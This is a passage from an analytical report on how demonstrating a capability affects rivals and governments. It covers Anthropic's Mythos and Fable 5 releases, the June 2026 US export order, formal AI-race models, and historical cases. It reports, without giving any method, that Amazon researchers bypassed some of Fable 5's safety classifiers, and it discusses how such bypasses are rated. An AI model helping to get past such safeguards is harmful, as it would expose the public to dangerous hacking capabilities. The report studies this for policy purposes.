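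The open-source figures probably understate what Glasswing achieved, because large partners also repaired their own products. Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. At 21 notable organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious flaws made public was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above in May. Some of this increase may have come from the money spent on the search rather than from Mythos, since older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

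In its first months, Mythos found flaws in open-source software much faster than maintainers could repair them, so Glasswing fell short of its aim there. This is not a perverse effect in Hirschman's terms, but it would become one if attackers learned of the unrepaired flaws through the reports and used them.

### Fable 5 and the order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted Glasswing partners. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like dangerous hacking. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error. The release tested Anthropic's hope that the public could safely use a model this capable.

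Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, then reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and concerns about Chinese access alarmed the administration. Amazon does not appear to have said publicly what it wanted officials to do.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He ordered it not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the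 law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it turned off both models for all customers.

Press reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Bloomberg found none in the letter. Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, in the Miami Herald). Both accounts can be true, because Lutnick named a danger without giving evidence for it. Anthropic complained that the letter had no specific details.

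### The "is informed" letter

Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. An "is informed" letter is a private notice from the Commerce Department telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Since the letter goes to one company, officials can act without first publishing a general rule.

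The department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the letters often precede broader public restrictions. It calls the Anthropic order's breadth unprecedented because the order covered every foreigner in the world.

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will get it. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had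 never before used the power in the 2018 act.

Neither power fit the order well. Users of Fable 5 send requests to Anthropic's computers and get answers back, but never receive a copy of the model. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely in this way was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order also covered Canadians and Britons.

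An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same abilities and whether he had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. Their questions appear in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office.

### Who lost access

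The government did not publish the order, so Anthropic's statements are the best public record of what the company turned off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), dated 12 June, says access to all its other models would continue. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company restored access to the two models.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Other Claude models |
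|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | general public | a small number of Glasswing partners | no change |
| 12 to 26 June | no customers | no customers | no change |
| 26 to 30 June | no customers | approved American organisations | no change |
| from 1 July | general public | approved American organisations, with talks about adding others | no change |

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that Anthropic suspended access a day after the order, but Anthropic announced the suspension on the day of the order. The order applied to Mythos 5, though lawyers and journalists often wrote that it covered "Mythos". Anthropic did not mention Mythos Preview by name, but its promise about all other models implies that Glasswing members could keep using it.

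American government testers were among those who lost access. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (Defense One, 2026) reported that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, could no longer use Mythos 5. One of its anonymous sources said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. But an American official said the NSA's red teams, which attack its own systems to find weaknesses, had lost Mythos altogether because their permission came through Glasswing, according to an editor at The Economist. Anthropic's statement supports Defense One's source, though the official could still be right if the agency or the government stopped the red teams from using the older model.

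The testers had found Mythos useful. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The official told The Economist's editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that this was an authorised test of internal networks. In either case, the export ban was meant to keep a hacking tool from foreign spies, but it took Mythos away from Americans who were using it to protect government secrets.

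### The return of the models

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again and wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could use it too. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes the partners as roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Fable 5 stayed offline.

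OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 the same day, but at the government's request it initially gave the model to only about 20 approved organisations. OpenAI called this a short-term step. Within two weeks, government limits on releases had spread to a second company, though OpenAI was responding to a request rather than an order.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to share information about misuse faster, and to provide computing power for government research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government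 standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a bypass is. Their draft has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily others could find it.

A scale like this could help officials decide when to step in. But its designers include the companies whose products it would rate, so officials would need to check the scores independently.

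### Was the order proportionate?

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that several weaker ones could identify them too. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, so foreign spies had little need for Fable 5 to do this. Anthropic also wrote that if the government applied the same standard to every company, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

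Anthropic ran these tests itself and was defending its own product, but some outside specialists agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said she had seen Amazon's findings and that they concerned defensive work. Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, had spoken to technical staff involved and said the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models. He organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. More than 80 security executives and experts had signed it by 14 June, and nearly 150 signed in all. Some worked for companies with a stake in the matter, such as Nvidia, a Glasswing partner. The signatories' main concern, which did not depend on Anthropic's tests, was that AI companies would try to avoid similar treatment by removing abilities that defenders need, while Chinese developers kept theirs.

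The officials' concern had some basis. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a broad enough bypass could have given anyone in the world the abilities that Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. No tester had found a bypass that broad, but Anthropic itself thought someone probably would eventually. Officials learned of a partial bypass within days of the release and could not be sure that there were no worse ones. Mayer Brown criticised much of the legal reasoning but accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the fear of foreign military use a factual basis.

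Anthropic supplied much of that basis. In April it had warned publicly that a model of this kind could severely damage economies, public safety and national security if it spread. That warning probably made officials more willing to believe the worst about a bypass in June.

The way the government acted is harder to justify. According to a person close to Anthropic, officials had tested Fable 5 before the release and approved it. The same person said the administration contacted the company about the bypass on the day of the order, which left almost no time to fix it. If the danger was a weakness in Fable's safeguards, it is also unclear why the order covered Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use. While both models were offline, OpenAI released its updated GPT-5.5-Cyber without similar restrictions. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to vetted defenders, as OpenAI did with its less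 restricted models, so vetting does not explain the different treatment. The administration's earlier quarrel with Anthropic may explain some of it, and Axios cites reports that personality clashes contributed to the order.

The best argument that the order did some good is that Anthropic strengthened its safeguards less than three weeks later, when the threat of a longer shutdown gave it a strong reason to hurry. But Anthropic could have trained the new classifier without turning the models off, and it had its own reasons to fix a publicly known bypass. Anthropic also says that government researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the improvement was small compared with the harm the shutdown caused. The government probably gained more from the promises of earlier access and faster information, though Anthropic had already worked with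 it on testing for nearly two years.

The order worked against Anthropic's aim of showing that the public could use such a model safely. It also hurt the government's own aim of protecting American networks, at least for two weeks. Chatham House noted that it cut off cyber defenders in partner countries. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* reports that Zhou Hongyi cited the Fable 5 ban as proof that China must not leave such a weapon solely in others' hands. His company was already building its tool, but the ban made it easier for him to argue for more support.

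### Access in December 2026

The Commerce Department does not appear to have imposed another such order by early December. The executive order of 2 June relies on voluntary cooperation, so companies may still release models without a licence. But withdrawing the controls did not settle whether the department has the power to restrict remote access to a model, and another company could receive a similar letter.

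For the most part, Anthropic now decides who can use its models for advanced security work. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, which include Mythos 5.1 and have fewer automatic blocks. Glasswing members move to a level called Specialized Access. People without approval can use Anthropic's public models with the usual safeguards.

Foreign governments cannot count on access to these models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and reportedly did not give it to AISI, which had tested Mythos Preview in the spring. British officials worried that this was part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The June order may have made Anthropic more cautious about foreign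 users, but it could have had other reasons for withholding the model.

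## What models of technology races say about revealing a capability

A demonstration shows rivals that a capability is possible, which gives them a reason to work harder. It also shows them that someone else is ahead, which may be a reason to give up. Stalin and Google's executives both sped up, but economists have described conditions in which a rival would slow down instead. Other models of technology races deal with how much safety the competitors sacrifice.

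### When rivals speed up and when they give up

Economists have studied this mainly in patent races, where firms compete for a prize that only one can win. A little more research may decide the race for a firm that is level with its rival, but it will probably achieve nothing for a firm that is far behind, so the trailing firm cuts back or quits. Economists call this the discouragement effect. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) mentions early studies of it by Fudenberg and colleagues (1983) and by Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1985, 1987).

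Both reactions appear in a model by Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*. Two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. At every moment each firm chooses its effort, meaning the rate at which it can expect breakthroughs, and pays a cost that grows with the square of that effort. Suppose the patent is worth 1, the cost is half the square of the effort, and the firms discount the future at a rate of 0.1. If they can see each other's progress, the equations give these efforts:

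| | Rival has no breakthrough | Rival has one breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Firm has no breakthrough | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Firm has one breakthrough | 0.47 | 0.70 |

When a rival makes its first breakthrough, a firm without one cuts its effort by 29 per cent, while a firm that already has one raises its effort by 48 per cent. Harris and Vickers likewise found that firms invest most when they are equally close to the finish. But Kocourek also cites a 2004 model by Johannes Hörner in which the leader earns money throughout the race, and firms don't always compete hardest when the race is closest. That model may fit AI companies better, since they sell products long before anyone wins.

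The reaction also depends on what a follower can still gain. The loser of a patent race gets nothing, but a country that builds the second atomic bomb ends the first country's monopoly. This helps explain why the Soviet Union did not give up in 1945, although it was years behind. A follower can also wait and learn. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may delay entering a market to benefit from a rival's experiments.

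A firm might therefore reveal a breakthrough to discourage its rival. In Kocourek's model, a firm does this at once only if the research is so hard that the rival will probably stay behind for a long time. If the research is easy, the firm keeps quiet, because a rival that soon caught up would work harder if it knew the race was close. The model assumes that firms can prove their success without giving away technical secrets. It also assumes they know from the start that the invention is possible, so it leaves out a demonstration's role as an existence proof, which mattered so much after Hiroshima.

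### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Patent races usually have no accidents. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, added one to a race to build the first very powerful AI. A journal published the model in 2016. It uses five symbols:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability. Chance sets it separately for each team, and every value from 0 to *µ* is equally likely.
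- *µ* is the highest possible capability. When it is large, skill matters more than risk-taking.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it minds a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whichever team caused it.

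The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

**No team knows any team's capability, including its own.** All teams choose the same safety level. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, all teams choose complete safety.

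**Each team knows only its own capability.** In this case, a team chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or complete safety if that value is more than 1. Weak teams take more risk than strong teams, which can be careful because they will probably win anyway.

**Everyone knows every capability.** Only the gap between the two best teams, *Δ*, now matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level below *s* − *Δ*, so it would get less than *s* − *Δ* from winning. It gets (1 − *e*)*s* if the leader wins. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if *Δ* is larger than *e*.

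### An example with two teams

Suppose there are two teams, *e* is 0.5 and *µ* is 1. The stronger team has a capability of 0.9.

If neither team knows either team's capability, both choose complete safety and there is no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and wins, so the chance of disaster is 40 per cent whichever weaker team it faces.

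If the rival's capability is also public, publishing a capability of 0.9 can make the race much more dangerous or completely safe, depending on how strong the rival is. Against a rival at 0.75, the gap is 0.15, so the leader's safety falls to 0.15/0.5 = 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. Against a rival at 0.3, the gap is 0.6, so the leader can choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

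The model averages over every pair of capabilities the teams might have. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity *e* | Highest capability *µ* | Nobody knows any | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts for any real race.

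### When more information raises the danger

In this model, the race is at least as safe when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, as when teams know something. Learning their own capability can make the race more dangerous but never safer, because weak teams then know that they need to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this complete ignorance, since teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build.

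The effect of learning a rival's capability is less simple. For two teams with enmity of up to about 0.62, public information is more dangerous than private information when

*µ* > ((1 + *e*)² + *e*²) / (3*e*).

When enmity is 0.5, the turning point is 5/3, so public information is safer in the table's first row and more dangerous in the second. For higher enmity, the turning point comes from a cubic equation and is about 1.44 when *e* is 0.9. At the maximum enmity of 1, public information is never safer, and it is more dangerous whenever *µ* is above 1.

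This is because the danger arises in different situations when capabilities are private and when they are public. When they are private, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With two teams, doubling *µ* cuts the chance that both are weak to about a quarter of what it was. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from the two leading teams being close in capability, and doubling *µ* cuts the chance of that only by about half.

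Adding teams always increases the risk when capabilities are public or when no team knows any capabilities, even its own. When capabilities are private and *µ* is high, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to have low capability. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 4, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five. These results are relevant to existence proofs because an existence proof can bring new teams into the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

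The public case only partly matches a demonstration, because in it everyone's capability becomes known at once. After a real demonstration, rivals know more about the demonstrator, but the demonstrator may know no more about them. Armstrong and colleagues did not solve the model for that case.

### How luck changes the result

In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They studied two states and gave each a chance of winning that depends on its performance *k*, which is its capability minus its safety. State 1 wins with probability

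*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *e* here is the mathematical constant 2.718 and not enmity. The new symbol *m* is decisiveness, or how reliably better performance leads to victory. If one state is 0.2 ahead in performance, it wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 73 per cent when *m* is 5, and 98 per cent when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the one from 2013.

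The new model confirms that learning one's own capability never makes the race safer, and that enmity makes it more dangerous. But it limits the warning about public information. With enmity of 0.9 and *µ* of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above about 6. When luck matters more than that, cutting corners gains a state little even in a close race, so both states become more careful. Public information also still reassures a leader that is far ahead. (For the case without luck, they print the condition for two teams with a cube where the 2013 formulas give a square.)

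In models of races where the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, each state spends less on safety because its own precautions protect it less.

A demonstration may make a race more decisive. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, estimates in 1939 and 1940 of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much an extra year of work would achieve. By 1942 the estimates were much closer together, and American spending rose steeply. Their model keeps decisiveness, *m*, fixed during a race. But a successful test that shows every competitor which approach works could raise *m* while also revealing that two rivals are close, which is the most dangerous combination in the model.

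Emery-Xu and colleagues tested these ideas on a few historical cases. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal of long-range missiles in the hope that the United States would feel too far behind to compete. The United States instead built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. They think the boast failed because the Soviet Union did not back it up, so American planners had to guess. By contrast, they classify the launch of Sputnik in 1957 as public information in a close race. The United States launched its own satellite four months later.

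These cases fit the model but do not test it well. Emery-Xu and colleagues count the missile race as a case of private information, but the rocket that launched Sputnik was a version of a Soviet long-range missile, so the launch was also public evidence about that race. With so few cases, a different classification could change the result.

### Seeing a rival stop

Knowing what a rival can do is different from knowing whether it has stopped developing the technology. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop a technology that becomes more profitable as it advances, but developing it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm that stops keeps the technology it already has. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would want to stop if its rival stood still, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and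 stop too.

If the news arrives slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops first loses ground while its rival carries on unaware. *Racing to the Precipice* seems to support keeping teams ignorant, but the teams in its model choose their level of safety only once, so they cannot respond when a rival slows down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes related work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace.

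However, faster news does not always help. If each firm suspects that the other might never stop, it may prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. The faster the proof arrives, the less a firm loses by waiting. At moderate levels of trust, monitoring can therefore be fast enough to break an agreement to stop together but still too slow to make stopping first worthwhile.

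A demonstration of capability is no evidence of restraint, and it might even convince rivals that the demonstrator is still racing.

### Warnings that reveal progress

A warning about a dangerous capability can also reveal progress. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), Haotian Ding (not the Ding who wrote about China's AI plan) modelled this after the Claude Mythos announcement. In the model, a laboratory has verified evidence of a danger and can publish it so that others can protect themselves. The warning gives a rival a new reason for caution, because the danger is real. But the rival may also conclude that the laboratory is ahead, which makes catching up more valuable. Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were too large, the same news would discourage it.

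Advanced laboratories have more to lose if a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. In one of Ding's numerical examples, 18 per cent of advanced laboratories with evidence of a danger publish it, compared with 28 per cent of less advanced ones. The rival speeds up after 61 per cent of the warnings. If laboratories can also report confidentially to some of the defenders, the rival speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings, and laboratories report more dangers in total.

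Ding also found that voluntary warnings lower the risk of an accident, even though they sometimes speed up a rival, if the laboratory's only gain from a warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory would stay silent if it expected the warning to do more harm than good. But publicity or a subsidy can make a harmful warning worthwhile for the laboratory. Anthropic stood to gain commercially from its Mythos announcement, so this result does not show whether the announcement raised or lowered risk.

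Demonstrating a danger may not slow a race, however severe the danger is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when competitors would lose enough by coming second, they may deploy a technology as early as they would if there were no danger.

### Evidence from experiments and firms

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and move one step, or unsafe development and move one and a half. Unsafe choices had a higher immediate payoff but raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or drawing. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

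The researchers had predicted that players would choose more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. The players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices, but the opponent's last move did. After an unsafe move by the opponent, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the fullest versions of the analysis.

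The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and it depended on the player's own previous move. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Players also could not leave the race, so the experiment cannot show whether people who are far behind give up.

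Evidence from real firms is mostly indirect. Ding cites a 2025 study by Heinle and colleagues, who found that when a company publishes a short-term earnings forecast, rivals take it as a sign of good long-term prospects and invest more. This supports the idea that rivals read more into a disclosure than it contains, but the study looked at earnings forecasts, not technical breakthroughs.

Ding's other example is closer to a demonstration. OpenAI reported that it began a focused effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. The rumours were evidently enough to change what the company worked on. But companies rarely announce that a rival's success persuaded them to abandon a project, so reported examples probably make discouragement look rarer than it is.

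### What the models leave out

All these models assume a fixed set of competitors who know they are racing. The virologists who made bird flu more transmissible had no such rival, and Make Sunsets was not racing the Mexican government. An existence proof can also change a state's decision about whether to enter a race at all. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that most countries have never tried to build nuclear weapons, and that a fuller model would include that decision.

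The competitors' aims are also fixed in these models. Enmity stays the same whatever a rival does, but in a security dilemma a test can make a neighbour more hostile. A demonstrator that misjudges this effect will also misjudge how dangerous the race is, because enmity determines how much safety each side gives up.

If governments appear in these models at all, they are usually competitors. None of the models of disclosure includes an official who can classify a result, require an export licence or ban an experiment, or a public that can press officials to do so. Secrecy in these models is either a choice competitors make or a condition of the race, so the models cannot be used to predict when a demonstration will lead someone else to impose it.

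Moratoria fare slightly better in these models. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can stop by themselves, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a country could support a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In both, competitors stop because they fear the technology, whereas the flu researchers paused partly because they feared that a government would stop them.

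## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The cases are a better guide to how governments behave than models of technology races are. The last column of the table rates the evidence that each demonstration changed what people did. It does not rate how much harm they did.

| Demonstration | Stated aim | Reaction | Delay | Already under way | Reversed? | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
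| Atomic bomb on Hiroshima, August 1945 | end the war; for some, prepare for international control | Soviet emergency bomb programme | 14 days | small project since 1942 | no | strong for scale and speed |
| Bird flu that spreads between ferrets, 2011 | better pandemic preparation | US board advises redaction; researchers pause | about 3 months after a conference talk | dual-use proposals since 2007 | advice reversed after 3 months | strong for early 2012, weak for the 2026 ban |
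| Iron release off Haida Gwaii, July 2012 | restore salmon, sell carbon credits | treaty parties adopt binding limits | a year after the news broke | talks since 2008 | no, but not in force | moderate |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | test the program | South Korea's trillion-won AI plan | 2 days | about three quarters of the money | no | strong for timing |
| The same match | the same | China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 | 16 months | AI policy since 2015 | no | weak to moderate |
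| Make Sunsets' balloons, April 2022 | cool the planet as a business | Mexico says it will prohibit such experiments | 9 months | non-binding treaty decision of 2010 | no, but no binding rule followed | strong |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | get feedback | Google hurries its own products | under 2 weeks | chatbot in limited public trials | no | strong for priorities |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | support research | rivals promise faster releases; US restricts a chip | days; 3 months | most of the releases and the chip rule | chip rule eased after 3 months | weak |
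| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | give defenders a head start | Chinese firm 360 promotes a rival; White House resists wider access | 2 to 3 weeks | 360's own AI tools | resistance ended within weeks | weak for 360, stronger for the White House |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | show that the public can use such a model safely | US export order; Anthropic shuts the model down | 3 days | a quarrel with Anthropic | yes, after 18 days | strong, though a reported bypass was the trigger |

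The evidence linking a demonstration to a policy reaction is usually best when the reaction came quickly, because few other events could have intervened. This makes quick reactions look more typical than they may be. If a ministry takes three years to start a programme in response to a foreign test, historians will find it much harder to connect the two.

### Reactions from people the demonstrators were not addressing

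None of these four organizations was seeking the reaction that followed its demonstration. DeepMind wanted to test a Go program, and two governments later published AI plans. OpenAI wanted feedback from ChatGPT users but alarmed Google's founders. Make Sunsets was looking for customers when Mexico's environment ministry responded. Planktos was seeking investors and carbon credit buyers but also attracted the attention of treaty bodies.

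Hiroshima and the ferret experiments are the main exceptions. James Byrnes wanted the bomb to impress Moscow, and it did, but Stalin concluded that he must not show weakness. Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka wanted governments to worry about bird flu, but the American government's advisers read their papers closely and saw the papers themselves as the concern. Fable 5 is a partial exception, since officials had reportedly tested and approved the model before its release.

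Demonstrators can prepare for an unexpected audience by listing everyone who might lose money, security or authority if the demonstration succeeds. Iseman could easily have put the Mexican government on that list. A list would not have helped Byrnes, who knew who was watching but misjudged how they would respond.

### Existing work and new work

Most of the rival programmes in the table existed before the demonstration and got more money, more staff or an earlier deadline because of it. An organisation with an existing project can react within days because it already has people who want a bigger budget and know how to spend it.

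The restrictions fit this pattern less well. Before the dispute, the flu researchers had no pause planned, and Mexico does not appear to have been drafting a prohibition when Iseman launched his balloons. Officials still used existing measures where they could. Mexico cited the biodiversity decision of 2010, and the Dutch government applied export rules it already had.

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which settled one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous mathematical questions, is a clearer exception. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company said it began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of these problems. It set a new internal model to work on the others, with roughly 10,000 AI agents and a budget in the millions of dollars, and announced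 the proof a week later.

After hearing rumours of an atomic bomb, the Soviet Union still needed years to build reactors and uranium mines. A company that already has a powerful general-purpose AI model can apply it to a new problem the day it hears a rumour. In fields where AI does most of the work, rivals may therefore need much less of a head start than they did in the older cases.

### Quick restrictions and slower rules

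Officials in a hurry used powers they already had. The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 with a kind of letter it had often sent to chip companies, and withdrew the controls 18 days later. The German research ministry held up the LOHAFEX ocean experiment for about two weeks. The American biosecurity board could only give advice, which it changed after three months.

Rules written specifically for the issue usually took years. The treaty amendment on ocean fertilisation dates from 2013 and is still not in force. The United States published a carefully negotiated policy on risky pathogen research in 2024, and the president overrode it in the month it was due to take effect.

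There are exceptions in both directions. Alaska's Kenai Peninsula Borough wrote a permit rule within months of a company's surprise cloud-seeding tests. The United States issued its dual-use policy in March 2012, about three months after the board's advice on the flu papers, helped by a 2007 proposal. The 2026 ban on funding dangerous pathogen research was slow to arrive and remains in force. Mexico has neither withdrawn its announcement nor turned it into law.

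A short restriction can still do damage if it comes at a bad moment, as it did for LOHAFEX's scientists and the American testers who lost access to Mythos 5.

### What declared intentions were worth

Rivals largely ignored the demonstrators' stated intentions. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, which did not reassure Google. Anthropic said that Mythos was for defenders, but the founder of 360 compared it to a nuclear weapon. Rivals have good reason to discount stated intentions, because these can change while the capability remains.

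Lawmakers paid more attention to purpose. Florida's ban depends on what a release is for, and the treaty bodies that restricted ocean fertilisation made exceptions for research.

India's first nuclear test is a useful check, because the Indian government put its declared intention into the name of the event.

### India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert with the force of about 8,000 tons of TNT, according to the Nuclear Museum. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Its leaders said they needed the technology for moving earth, mining and digging canals (Hafeez 2024, *The Legacy of India's Nuclear Weapons Test*). Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion* also lists getting more oil out of underground reservoirs as a declared use.

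Foreign governments had reason to doubt that the explosion was peaceful, because an explosive that can dig a canal can also destroy a city. Raja Ramanna, who led the team, admitted in 1997 that it had been a weapons test. Hafeez notes that India has never tried to use a nuclear device for peaceful purposes.

Pakistan had started its own bomb programme more than two years earlier. Nuclear Weapon Archive dates the decision to 24 January 1972, when President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto held a secret meeting in Multan after Pakistan's defeat in the Bangladesh war. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, gives 20 January.

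Bhutto's public position in 1974 was misleading. A U.S. Department of State cable sent after India's test reported that he had rejected opposition demands for a nuclear weapons programme. An observer who relied on his public statements would have dated Pakistan's decision far too late, and might have blamed the Indian test for it. American intelligence analysts were less easily misled. They wrote in the U.S. Department of State's *Pakistan's Response to the Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974) that Bhutto wanted Canada and Belgium to keep helping with existing nuclear projects, which he hoped would eventually give Pakistan a nuclear option. He also wanted security guarantees from nuclear powers, and hoped to use the anger at India to obtain conventional arms.

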